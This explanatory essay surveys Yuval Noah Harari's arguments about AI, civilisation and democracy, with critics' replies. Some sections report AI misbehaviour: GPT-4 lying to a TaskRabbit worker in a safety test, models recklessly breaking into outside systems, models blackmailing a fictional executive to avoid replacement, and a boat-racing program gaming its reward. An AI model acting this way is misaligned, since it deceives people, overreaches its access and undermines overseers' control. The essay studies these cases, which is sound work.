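# Yuval Noah Harari on AI, Civilisation and Democracy

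## Who is Yuval Noah Harari, and what did he say about AI before ChatGPT?

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and writes best-selling books about all of human history. Since the mid-2010s he has been one of the best-known non-technical commentators on artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that AI differs from every earlier technology because it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself, and that its command of language endangers the institutions people built with language, above all democracy. He put the argument in that form only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. But he had published most of its parts by January 2020, and the strengths and weaknesses of his later claims go back to that earlier work.

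Harari began as a specialist in medieval and early modern warfare. His 2002 Oxford doctorate examined Renaissance soldiers' memoirs. Back in Jerusalem he taught an undergraduate survey of world history, and its twenty lectures became *Sapiens*, published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. It has sold more than 25 million copies, according to *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari*, a profile in The Atlantic. He followed it with *Homo Deus* (2016 in English), about the future; *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), about the present; and *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. He also co-founded Sapienship, which tries to focus public debate on technological disruption, ecological collapse and nuclear war, according to his World Economic Forum profile. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* lists him as a distinguished research fellow at Cambridge University's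 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival.

### Shared fictions

Harari's later arguments about AI all rest on his explanation of why humans, rather than chimpanzees, run the planet. In *Why humans run the world* (2015), he said he would bet on a chimpanzee over a human if the two had to survive on an island. But he argued that a thousand humans would easily beat a thousand chimpanzees, because chimpanzees cooperate only with individuals they know. Bees cooperate in large numbers but cannot reorganise their society, for example by executing the queen and founding a republic. Humans can cooperate with countless strangers and also change the rules, which Harari attributes to strangers' ability to believe the same story.

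Harari calls the things that such stories create "fictions". They exist because many people believe the same story about them. Nobody can eat a dollar bill, but a stranger will trade bananas for one as long as everybody believes in its value. Harari puts nations, corporations, gods and human rights in the same class. His drier term, "intersubjective reality", fits better than "fiction", because a dollar that buys bananas is not false in the way that a forged dollar is. The idea also explains how societies can change faster than genes do. In *Sapiens* his example is France in 1789, where people switched almost overnight from believing in the divine right of kings to believing in the sovereignty of the people, and began to cooperate differently as a result.

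If an institution depends on what people say and believe about it, whoever gains influence over the words gains influence over the institution. In 2015 Harari was worried about jobs, bodies and data, and was not yet saying much about machines gaining this kind of influence.

### What *Homo Deus* argued

The book's case starts from biology, and an extract, *The rise of the useless class* (2017), sets it out in three steps. First, every animal, including humans, is an assemblage of organic algorithms (procedures for turning inputs into a result) shaped by natural selection. Second, a calculation gives the same result whatever the calculator is made of, so two beads plus two beads make four on a wooden abacus or an iron one. Third, a non-organic algorithm may therefore in time match or surpass anything an organic one can do. If the argument holds, nobody can count on any ability remaining exclusive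 to humans for ever, but it does not establish when machines would catch up. It also depends entirely on the first step, which many biologists would not accept.

Harari also argued that intelligence, the ability to solve problems, is separating from consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. Until recently, only conscious beings could diagnose a disease. In Edge's *Death Is Optional*, a 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he guessed that computers might not become conscious for 500 years, if ever, but could still overtake people at particular tasks very quickly. A self-driving car can't do most of the things a taxi driver can, but it only has to drive to replace one. Thousands of years of specialisation have made people easier to replace. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to knap flint, find edible mushrooms and track a mammoth, whereas a cardiologist's work is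 narrow enough for a machine to do. Harari told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, that there is no morality without consciousness, and that one of his worries was a superintelligence, an AI better than people at essentially every intellectual task, that had no consciousness.

If machines judge better than people do, people will start to defer to them. Harari thought this would shift authority as much as the rise of humanism did. By humanism he means the belief that human feelings are the highest authority in politics, markets and ethics. At the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York that published his talk as *Homo Deus* (2017), he used choosing a book as an example. A medieval reader asked the priest, who recommended the Bible. A modern reader wanders round a bookshop and follows a gut feeling. An online customer gets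 a suggestion from Amazon's software, which has tracked millions of similar buyers. Amazon's Kindle e-reader already records which pages people hurry through and where they give up. With face recognition, and then sensors for blood pressure and brain activity (which he expected within five to ten years), Amazon would know the emotional effect of every sentence in *War and Peace* on someone who has since forgotten most of it. It could then recommend what to study, whom to date and how to vote.

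Harari calls the worldview that places authority in data "dataism". He argued that algorithms need only be better than the average person for dataism to prevail, and that people choose careers and spouses badly. He gave the example of Google Maps, where drivers stop relying on their instincts after following them into a few traffic jams.

The last step is political. Twentieth-century states, including Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, built schools, hospitals and sewers for the masses because they needed healthy soldiers and workers. Armies have since come to rely on small professional forces and drones, and Harari expected the civilian economy to follow. Once elites no longer need most people, they lose their reason to invest in them. The result would be what he calls a "useless class", by which he later said he meant useless to the economic and political system, not to their friends and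 family. These people would be unemployable, not just unemployed, because new jobs help only if humans do them better than machines. A farmhand could become a car worker and then a cashier because these were all low-skill jobs, but a 50-year-old cashier cannot so easily become a software engineer. Harari was not much worried about Sweden, which could tax and redistribute, but he was worried about Bangladesh, because he saw no prospect of Washington taxing Google to support Bangladeshi textile workers.

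He imagined an upgraded elite above this class. Healing the sick is egalitarian because it brings people back to a norm, but upgrading the healthy has no norm and favours whoever can pay. Economic inequality could therefore turn into biological inequality for the first time, and the new elite might really be abler than everyone else, whereas kings only imagined that they were abler than peasants.

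It is hard to say how much of this Harari was predicting. He told the Carnegie audience that these were possibilities, not forecasts, and Smith (2016) reported in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* that he called the split "a distant possibility". Yet in the same Carnegie talk he thought it "very likely" that *Homo sapiens* would disappear within a century or two, and said he would stand behind the prediction that AI will fundamentally change the job market. I think most readers would agree that the disclaimers are sincere, but people tend to repeat the confident statements instead.

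### Hacking humans

*21 Lessons* brought these themes closer to the present, as did an Atlantic essay of the same year, "Why Technology Favors Tyranny". Harari's most compact version came in January 2020 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, in a speech that the Forum published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020). He offered a formula:

B × C × D = AHH

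B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power and D for data. Their product, AHH, is the ability to hack humans. Hacking a person here means knowing their body, feelings and choices well enough to predict and steer them.

His example was North Korea in twenty years' time, where everyone has to wear a biometric bracelet. The data (D) are the wearer's blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity, recorded around the clock. Computing power (C) lets the state process those readings for the whole population at once. Biological knowledge (B) lets it identify which bodily pattern goes with which feeling. If a man claps and smiles when he hears the leader on the radio, but his readings match anger, he is in the gulag the next day. The formula has no units and can't be used to measure anything, but multiplying the factors means that if any one is close to zero, so is the product. Harari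 says the Gestapo and the KGB could not do this because they lacked the biological knowledge, the computing power and enough data.

He added that humans should get used to being "hackable animals", and phrases like that one have since been used online to misrepresent him. In *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'* (2023), Uliana Malashenko of the fact-checking outlet Lead Stories examined an Instagram video that presented Harari as revealing a plan to keep "useless people" quiet with drugs and computer games. The words came from the 2015 conversation with Kahneman, who had asked about mass unemployment and unrest. Harari replied that he had no solution and called his answer "a wild guess". Logically Facts (2022) found that a YouTube comedian had edited his 2018 Davos speech so that a warning about elites hacking organisms sounded like a statement of intent. AAP FactCheck's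 *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words* cites a World Economic Forum spokesman who said Harari was neither an adviser nor an employee.

### The scholarly case against him

Darshana Narayanan, a neuroscientist who spent a decade studying how marmosets communicate, made a far more serious complaint in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs. She calls Harari a "science populist", a gifted storyteller who leaves out doubt, and lists errors in his books. *Sapiens* says that chimpanzees fight together against cheetahs, but the two species do not live in the same parts of Africa; a biologist she consulted suspects that Harari meant leopards. It also says that all apes and monkeys have vocal languages, although researchers agree that language, a rule-bound system of symbols that also refer to one another, is unique to humans. *Homo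 Deus* says that the era of helplessness before natural epidemics was "probably over", but Covid-19 had killed more than six million people by official counts when she wrote.

Of these mistakes, the epidemic forecast is the most damaging, because it was a confident reading of a long-term trend, which is what Harari says he is good at, and it failed within a few years. Nothing in his argument depends on the claim about cheetahs, as Narayanan half concedes. The mistake about monkeys is worse scholarship, but correcting it helps his argument, because shared fictions need the kind of symbolic language that she says only humans have.

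More fundamentally, Narayanan objects that a bracelet reading can't show why a heart is racing, since the cause may be an old enemy, a new lover or a cup of coffee. She also cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's finding that facial movements carry no inherent emotional meaning. If she is right, the B in Harari's formula is much smaller than he assumed. She checked the footnote to his statement that dataism has "already conquered most of the scientific establishment", and reports that non-scientists wrote three of the four books it cites.

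The anthropologist C. R. Hallpike had made a similar criticism earlier, in *A Response to Yuval Harari's 'Sapiens'* (2017). In the conclusion, which Capitalism Magazine reprinted, he wrote that Harari's broadly correct facts are not new and that he often gets things wrong when he offers ideas of his own. He called the book "infotainment".

Harari's best defence predates both critics and comes from his Edge conversation with Kahneman. He said that he was neither a biologist nor a computer scientist and could not say whether the technologies were realisable, and that a historian's main task is to make people consider possibilities outside their field of vision. Kahneman, who had read *Sapiens* twice, said that it seemed to invite readers to dismiss it as superficial and that he had found many of its ideas enriching. Harari's argument is a fair defence of the questions he raises, but it does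 not cover his many statements of fact about what science has established.

If the critics are right about all the biology, Harari can't present "organisms are algorithms" as settled science or rely on a machine that reads anger from a pulse. His argument about jobs is unaffected, because it doesn't require humans to be algorithms, only that software can do the particular task an employer pays for. Much of his argument about influencing people also survives. Narayanan herself says that Google, Facebook and others record what people do online in astounding detail and use it to influence them, which takes data and computing power but very little biology. She blames the companies' business model, and thinks Harari makes their power look inevitable. The bracelet would be frightening even if it didn't work, because a police state that trusted its readings would arrest people who had only drunk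 too much coffee.

### Has a useless class appeared?

Harari took his numbers on jobs from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers who estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk from computers within about twenty years. In the *Homo Deus* extract he turned their estimates into a 99% probability that telemarketers would lose their jobs by 2033, with cashiers at 97%, waiters at 94% and construction labourers at 88%. This overstates the source, because Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could technically take over, not how many employers would replace their staff.

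Thirteen of the twenty years have passed, and cashiers, waiters and construction labourers still go to work, but this alone settles little because the forecast has years left to run. Harari defines the useless class strictly, as people who are unemployable, not merely out of work. He would be right only if large numbers of people lost their work to machines and then could not find any other, even after retraining. If firms hire fewer beginners, that hurts people trying to start a career, but it falls far short of this test. A slowdown confined to office jobs would also affect different work from the kind he stressed, since his example was the cashier who could not become a software engineer, and most of the jobs on his list are manual or service work.

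Kahneman gave a reason for caution in the Edge conversation. As a graduate student more than fifty years earlier, he had worried about computers displacing people, but it had not been an immediate problem then. Harari compared such predictions to the boy who cried wolf, but held that the wolf comes closer with every generation. This reply is hard to test because no single year's job figures could count against it.

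Narayanan wrote in 2022 that algorithms would not take all our jobs anytime soon, and so far they have not. She also made the bolder claim that the whole worry was a false crisis. But Harari was mostly asking what work would be left for people by 2050, and AI has advanced a great deal since she wrote.

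## What does he mean when he says AI has hacked civilisation?

Ten days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023, The New York Times published an essay by Harari and two founders of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, called language "the operating system of human culture" and argued that AI's command of it gives AI access to everything people have built with words. The essay was also a plea to slow down, and Fortune (2023) reported it mainly as that. In late April Harari made the same argument alone in The Economist, in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*. A talk he gave that month, *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), uses almost the same words at greater length.

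The verb changed between the two essays. In March AI "can now hack" the operating system of civilisation, and by late April it "has thereby hacked" it. The argument only supports the March wording, because it concerns what AI could do:

1. Strangers cooperate through institutions that are shared fictions, such as law, money and religion.
2. People create and run these institutions with language. Nobody's DNA contains human rights. More than 90% of money is not even banknotes but information in computers, and it has value because of the stories that bankers and finance ministers tell about it.
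3. The printing press and the radio could only spread what humans had composed. AI can compose something new.
4. AI already handles language better than the average person, and it is improving.
5. AI can therefore change what people believe, and through their beliefs their institutions, without a body or consciousness.

In extracts quoted in *Yuval Harari's vision of the end of human history* (Bownds, 2023), Harari defines history as the interaction between biology and culture. He therefore expects its "human-dominated part" to end once AI produces the culture.

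Step 2 is only half true, because bankers don't work with language alone. In the April talk Harari named Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff as people who created little of value but told stories extremely well. Their cases support his point, since their stories moved billions of dollars, but they also count against it, since the stories couldn't change the facts. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed when customers asked for money that it didn't have, and Holmes's blood-testing machines didn't work.

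The operating system metaphor has a second problem. A hacked computer runs an intruder's instructions as if they were the owner's, whereas in courts and parliaments it matters a great deal who is speaking. Even a flawless statute that an AI drafts in seconds stays a draft until a legislature passes it. Producing text doesn't guarantee an audience either. When the economist Pierre Lemieux discussed the essay for Econlib in 2023, a reader commented that nobody need ever read what a bot writes, because text is plentiful and attention is scarce. That objection has held up much better than Lemieux's own doubt that artificial minds could advance quickly, which he based on the few hundred thousand years that human minds and culture had taken to develop together.

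In his 2023 argument, Harari doesn't explain how a machine would acquire authority. He later argued that people will hand it over, because AI can do the work of the officials who now hold it.

### Knives, coffee machines and AlphaGo

That answer depends on AI being an agent, by which he means something that learns, changes and makes decisions by itself. In a January 2026 speech at Davos, transcribed by Digital Watch, he compared AI to a knife that can decide whether to cut salad or commit murder. He has also contrasted AI with the atom bomb, which cannot choose its target.

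Harari's coffee machine is a more modest example. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2024), he complained that companies now attach the label "AI" to coffee machines and even shoes. He returned to the machine in his Tanner Lecture at Oxford in May 2026. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, he calls a machine a tool if it follows a fixed procedure, and an agent if it learns its owner's preferences and acts on them. An email filter that learns what its owner deletes and hides similar messages would be an agent by this standard, though few people would say that it threatens civilisation.

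AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's DeepMind, is a better example. Harari told El País in July 2026 that it won in 2016 by inventing a new way to play. In the second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, its 37th move looked so odd that commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played it about one time in ten thousand. DeepMind's engineers had set the goal of winning and left the program to choose its own moves.

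Harari argued in the Tanner Lecture that every intelligence depends on a particular environment, in reply to critics who say that Go is a small, orderly world and that an AI would be helpless in a jungle. Bankers and lawyers, he said, hold power because they work inside systems that other people built, not because of any physical skill. He argued that by recording everything as data, modern societies have made a habitat for AI, much as ancient microbes made the atmosphere habitable for other creatures by filling it with oxygen. This answers the jungle objection well, but people still control AI's habitat in a way that microbes never controlled the air. An office, for example, can refuse to connect a program to its accounts.

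He also likes to read "AI" as "alien intelligence". In *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024), an interview with the IMF's magazine, he said he means an intelligence that comes from our own laboratories but makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans. He added at a March 2025 event that alien does not mean evil, according to Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025).

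### Offices, banks and scripture

The description of the Tanner Lecture calls AIs "native bureaucrats". Bureaucracies let strangers trust one another through files, rules and records, which humans find tedious but software can process without boredom. Harari expects AI to grant loans, decide university admissions, set prison sentences and carry out military strikes without rebelling first. His precedent is social media, where companies gave recommendation algorithms the newspaper editor's job of choosing what the public sees.

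This fixes the weak point in the 2023 essay. A loan refusal binds the applicant because it has the bank's authority, whether a clerk or a program made the decision, so the program doesn't need to persuade anybody. But Harari overstates the machines' competence. According to the lecture's description, AIs "effortlessly" remember all laws, yet since 2023 judges have fined lawyers for citing cases that chatbots made up.

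Harari told Edwards that every financial instrument so far came from a human imagination, but that an AI could invent instruments no human can understand, let alone regulate. A security fits his argument well because it is a contract, a set of words about who pays whom and when. The crisis of 2008 is a partial precedent, because banks had sold mortgage-based products that many buyers and regulators did not understand, though humans had created those products without AI. Regulators could ban whatever they can't understand, but Harari said at Davos that a country that banned such American products might cut itself off from the American financial system.

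His forecasts about money are shakier. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that, in a conversation with The Economist's editor that year, he expected AIs to take control of the financial system and agreed with Elon Musk that money will disappear within ten years. As a reason, he had told Edwards that he uses Google all day and no money changes hands, only information. But Google depends on the ordinary money advertisers pay it, so the example doesn't show that money is disappearing.

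Religion is his example that relies most on words. At Davos, he said that Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, and that humans have authority in it only because they learn those words. Since an AI can remember every Jewish book and no rabbi can, he asked what happens to a religion of the book when the greatest expert on the book is an AI. In the April 2023 talk, he also imagined new cults forming around texts written by AI. Followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, already treat anonymous online posts as something like scripture. He remarked that religions have always claimed non-human authors for their holy books, and that the claim could now come true.

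The Talmud's story of the oven of Akhnai is a well-known reply to Harari's question about expertise. A heavenly voice declares that Rabbi Eliezer is right about a point of law, but the other rabbis overrule it because the Torah is "not in heaven" and the majority decides. They gave authority to a community of judges rather than to whoever knew best. An AI could still have enormous influence through the bureaucratic route if those judges came to rely on it.

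### Why he thinks AI need not feel anything

Harari said in April 2023 that AI could threaten people without being conscious or able to move around the physical world, though science fiction usually assumes it needs both. He said AI was still far from either. A machine has to inspire feelings in people to influence them, but it doesn't need feelings of its own. His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job in 2022 after saying publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari thought Lemoine was most probably wrong, but noted that he had risked a well-paid job for the program.

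At Davos he asked whether AI can think. He argued that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people. To those who call AI glorified autocomplete, he replied that humans don't know where their own next word comes from either. But he said that people who observe their thoughts will also find feelings such as pain, fear or love, and that there is so far "zero evidence" that AIs feel anything. An AI can describe love better than a poet, but the description is only words. He concluded that people who define themselves by verbal thinking will lose their sense of identity, and that their place in the world will depend on how much they value what words cannot express. The philosopher Žižek (2026), in *HARARI'S 2030s*, shares the premise that language is becoming an agent independent of humans, but doubts that Harari can foresee the result any better than the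 people Harari is warning.

The comparison with autocomplete doesn't show as much as Harari wants it to, because two processes can both be opaque from the inside without being alike. His argument about institutions still holds, since a loan decision has the same effect whether or not anything was felt in making it. His "zero evidence" claim is harder to reconcile with his statement in the same speech that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". He can mean only that they behave as though they had such a will.

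### The TaskRabbit story

Harari's main evidence that AI can lie is a test of GPT-4 that he describes in *Nexus*. Before the model's release, OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to check it for dangerous abilities. The test involved CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. GPT-4 hired a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve one, and when he asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Harari stresses that nobody programmed it to lie or taught it which lie would work.

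*The TaskRabbit example*, the testers' log published by the Alignment Research Center, shows how much people had helped GPT-4. In the opening prompt, the testers told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and the false name Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed, clicked and described the screen for it. The worker opened the account without asking any awkward questions.

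When GPT-4 then tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed giving the puzzle to a second copy of itself. This would not have worked, so a researcher replaced the idea with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who asked his question during this second round of requests. The model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then sent the excuse, and later a five-star review and a 10% tip. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the last solution, and the researcher ended the test.

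Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that the popular versions leave out most of this help. The blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* came to her analysis by asking how a program that can't solve a CAPTCHA could pay anyone. A companion post, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, adds that the model had finished its assigned task honestly and lied only because the researcher pushed it to continue. One could also argue that the testers had set up a deception before GPT-4 wrote anything, since the worker thought he was talking to Mary.

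These objections mean that the story is not evidence of an AI acting independently in the world, but they don't show that a human suggested the lie. The testers marked the one reasoning step that a human had written, and it was not the excuse. According to OpenAI's summary, which Boing Boing (2023) quoted, the model reasoned "when prompted to reason out loud", but asking a model to show its reasoning is not asking it to deceive. Harari concedes in *Nexus* that humans set the goal, and claims only that the model chose the means. The log supports his claim about the excuse, but not about the return to the worker, which was a human's idea.

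### Companies, speed and motives

The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", objects to this way of talking. In her view, people and corporations cause the harms when they deploy automated systems, and stories about powerful digital minds draw attention away from those responsible. If a bank's software rejects every applicant from one district, the bank would like the public to believe that "the AI decided". T. Emre Kalaycı makes a Marxist version of this complaint in *Harari ve Suleyman'ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi* (2026), where he places Harari's way of writing history and monopoly capital within the same ideology.

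Harari does blame companies. The New York Times essay attacked their race for market dominance, and at Davos he said that AIs would probably be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean. A company can also be responsible for what an AI decides to do, just as a dog's owner is liable when the dog decides to bite. But Bender is right about his habits of speech. For example, "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost" doesn't mention the companies involved.

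Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that the change will be as fast or as inevitable as Harari suggests. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that capability alone does not give AI power, because a model may do well in a test years before hospitals, courts or banks reorganise themselves around it, and those institutions move slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. This challenges the handover to AI on which Harari's mechanism depends. He can answer that social media companies handed the editor's job to algorithms within a few years, before most voters had noticed. That answer is strong for businesses with few rules and weaker for courts. The political scientist Henry Farrell takes a position between the two. The Blavatnik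 School of Government (2026), summarising his view before a lecture, described AI as a social technology like markets or bureaucracy, a means of reorganising relations among people. This view shares Harari's interest in institutions but does not treat AI as an alien.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, debated Harari in the French weekly Le Point in May 2023. LeCun has long held that AI will amplify human intelligence and that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate. He argues that humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers need not build it into machines. This counts against Harari's argument at Davos that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie, because AI did not come out of that process. Harari's defenders can reply that a machine needs no inherited drive to resist interference, because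 almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the machine off. LeCun's answer is to design the goals and limits better, so the two sides still disagree about whether engineers can do that reliably.

Mustafa Suleyman is a less obvious opponent, since he shares much of Harari's alarm. He co-founded DeepMind and was running the start-up Inflection AI when he debated Harari for The Economist in September 2023. He regards autonomy as a design choice, because companies can decline to build systems that set their own goals or improve themselves unsupervised. Harari doubts this would work because companies compete, and every one of them would have to decline. The two met again in November 2026, when Suleyman headed Microsoft's AI division, in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). They discussed whether far greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make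 the world harder to comprehend. They hold similar views on consciousness. In a 2025 essay, Suleyman warned against building AI that merely seems conscious, the danger Harari saw in the Lemoine affair.

### What kind of agent?

Much of this dispute comes from using "agent" to mean three different things: something that acts without supervision, something that produces new ideas, and something with aims of its own. Harari switches freely between these meanings.

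AI systems now act without supervision, sometimes in places where nobody wanted them to. In several cases disclosed in 2026, models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its own models had pursued their tasks recklessly. These cases are much better evidence that AI can act unsupervised than the TaskRabbit case, in which a human had to operate the browser.

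The evidence that AI can produce new ideas is stronger still. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Mathematicians had looked for an answer for eighty years, and no existing text contained one. This counts against a review of *Nexus* in Splice Today, which described language models as chopping up existing text and gluing the confetti back together. But mathematics, like Go, has a way to tell good ideas from bad ones. Religion has none, and in finance the test may come only with a crash, so an AI could be just as inventive in those fields without anyone knowing whether its inventions were any good.

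There is much less evidence that AIs have aims of their own. People chose the tasks that Anthropic's models were pursuing when they broke in. The nearest thing to Harari's "will to survive" comes from staged experiments such as Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which models from several developers blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace them, in a scenario that researchers had written to leave few alternatives. Harari's knife that decides to commit murder suggests an AI with its own aims, but his account of the bank, the court and the rabbi requires only something like a program that turns down loans for reasons no one can follow.

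## Why does he think AI threatens democracy, and dictators too?

An applicant rejected by such a program can still complain to a regulator, a newspaper or a court. *Nexus* is largely about whether those remedies will survive AI. Harari treats every large society as an information network, made up of people, documents and now computers that exchange information. Democracies and dictatorships are structured differently as networks, and he thinks AI could break either.

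### Does more information bring more truth?

In *Nexus*, Harari describes what he calls the "naive view", the belief that information leads to truth, and truth to wisdom and power, so the remedy for lies is more information. He quotes Ronald Reagan, who predicted in 1989 that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism, and he finds the same hope in Google's mission to organise the world's information. He grants that the view is often right, and gives the fall in child mortality as an example. Only three of the twelve children born in two generations of Goethe's family grew up. By 2020, 95.6% of children worldwide lived past fifteen, which doctors could not have achieved without sharing huge amounts of data.

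His counter-example is the printing press, which people often credit with the scientific revolution. Harari points out that Copernicus's 1543 book on the motion of the planets failed to sell out its first run of about 400 copies. *The Hammer of the Witches*, a manual from the 1480s by the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, sold much better. It described a satanic conspiracy and explained how to expose it. Harari links the manual to a witch craze that killed between 40,000 and 50,000 people.

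The history is more complicated than that. Owen Gingerich, a historian of astronomy, tracked down hundreds of surviving copies of Copernicus's book and found notes in them by many of the leading astronomers of the time, so a small print run was enough to reach the readers who mattered. Most of the witch-hunt killings also came about a century after Kramer wrote his manual. But *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) compared the dates of trials with those of the manual's editions and found that the manual did help the trials spread.

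Harari expects truth to lose an open contest with fiction, as he explained in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine. Finding out what happened in the Roman Empire takes years of Latin and archaeology, and the answer may be complicated and unwelcome. Anyone can make up a simple, flattering version in a minute. Truth therefore needs institutions that will pay for it, such as universities, newspapers and courts. He adds that networks need order as well as truth, and usually need order more. A physicist can't build an atom bomb without miners, engineers and farmers, and an ideology can motivate all of them whether or not it is true.

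The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu criticised this part of the theory in a 2024 review for The Washington Post. I think the criticism has some force. Harari himself says the bomb won't explode if the physics is wrong. Harari's examples show that people can cooperate on the basis of a falsehood, which is a weaker claim than saying that truth hardly matters to who wins.

### Networks that can admit mistakes

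Every network makes errors, so Harari judges networks by their self-correcting mechanisms, the ways they find and fix their own mistakes. Science has strong ones. In the 1980s, the Israeli scientist Dan Shechtman reported a kind of crystal that was thought to be impossible. Colleagues ridiculed him, but journals published his evidence, and he won the Nobel Prize in 2011. By contrast, biologists in Stalin's Soviet Union who contradicted the official but mistaken theory of heredity could lose their jobs or their lives.

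Harari describes a dictatorship as a network in which all information flows to one centre, which makes the decisions and has nobody to correct it. A democracy leaves most decisions to companies, associations and private people, who often don't consult the capital at all. It also lets voters dismiss whoever is at the centre. Elections alone can't guarantee that power, because a ruler who controls the courts and the press can hold one every four years and win 90% of the vote each time.

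The contrast is sometimes too sharp, because dictatorships can correct some errors. China's government dropped its zero-Covid policy within weeks of street protests in late 2022, though it never admitted the policy had been wrong. But citizens of a dictatorship have no dependable way to force such corrections.

### Facebook and the Rohingya

Harari's main evidence that algorithms have already damaged a society comes from Myanmar. In 2016 and 2017 the army and its local allies attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, after a small Rohingya armed group had raided police posts. A United Nations fact-finding mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* describes how calls for the Rohingya's destruction were made in temples, in officers' speeches, on YouTube and in anonymous Bluetooth messages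 in cafés, but Facebook differed from these because it was everywhere.

In a passage of *Nexus* that Monday Morning Memo reprints, Harari compares two Buddhist monks: Wirathu, who preached hatred of Muslims, and Vithuddha, who hid more than eight hundred of them in his monastery and told the mob outside that it would have to kill him too. Harari calls Facebook's algorithms the "kingmakers" between such men because they determined which posts went to the top of people's feeds and which groups Facebook recommended. According to Harari, nobody at the company told the algorithms to spread hatred. They could have promoted cooking classes or sermons on compassion, but Facebook's managers had set them the goal of increasing engagement, roughly the time and attention that users give the site, and outrage holds attention.

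The UN mission's 2018 report supports part of this. The investigators described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response as slow and ineffective, but they also called for an independent examination of how far the posts had led to real violence. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified anti-Rohingya content. It cited an internal company document showing that one of Wirathu's videos got more than 70% of its views because Facebook had suggested it to people watching something else.

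The evidence for amplification is good, but people were heavily involved too. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Myanmar's military had assigned as many as 700 people to a secret propaganda operation on Facebook. Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts. Harari's account is consistent with both facts, but his emphasis on what the algorithms "decided" makes them easy to forget.

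A Guardian review of *Nexus* complained that the book has "curious blind spots", including how little it says about capitalism. This omission matters most in the case of Myanmar. *The Alignment Problem* (2026), a blog post on the book, traces the pursuit of engagement to advertising. Websites gave their content away, needed adverts to pay for it, and so needed people to stay online for as long as possible. Harari tells much the same story. But he treats the goal of maximising engagement as a mistake by the people who set it, when it was also how Facebook made its money. Setting a better goal would have required someone willing to give up revenue.

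### Clausewitz and the paperclips

Harari uses the case to explain the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue what its makers or society want rather than a poor substitute for it. He draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote that war is the continuation of policy by other means. On this view, a battle is worth winning only if it serves the political aim. Harari gives the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which won its battles quickly but ended up strengthening Iran. Facebook's algorithms similarly succeeded at capturing attention while the society they were meant to serve suffered.

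His extreme case is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A factory owner tells a superintelligent computer to make as many paperclips as possible, and it conquers the planet for the raw materials. The computer has no malice and is doing what it was told. In a real but harmless case, OpenAI researchers in 2016 trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored more than human players without finishing the race.

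A human officer can ask what the war is for, but someone has to specify a computer's ultimate goal, and Harari doubts that philosophers can supply one. A rule against killing people fails if whoever applies it decides that some group is not fully human, as the Nazis did. A rule to minimise suffering requires a way to measure it, which nobody has.

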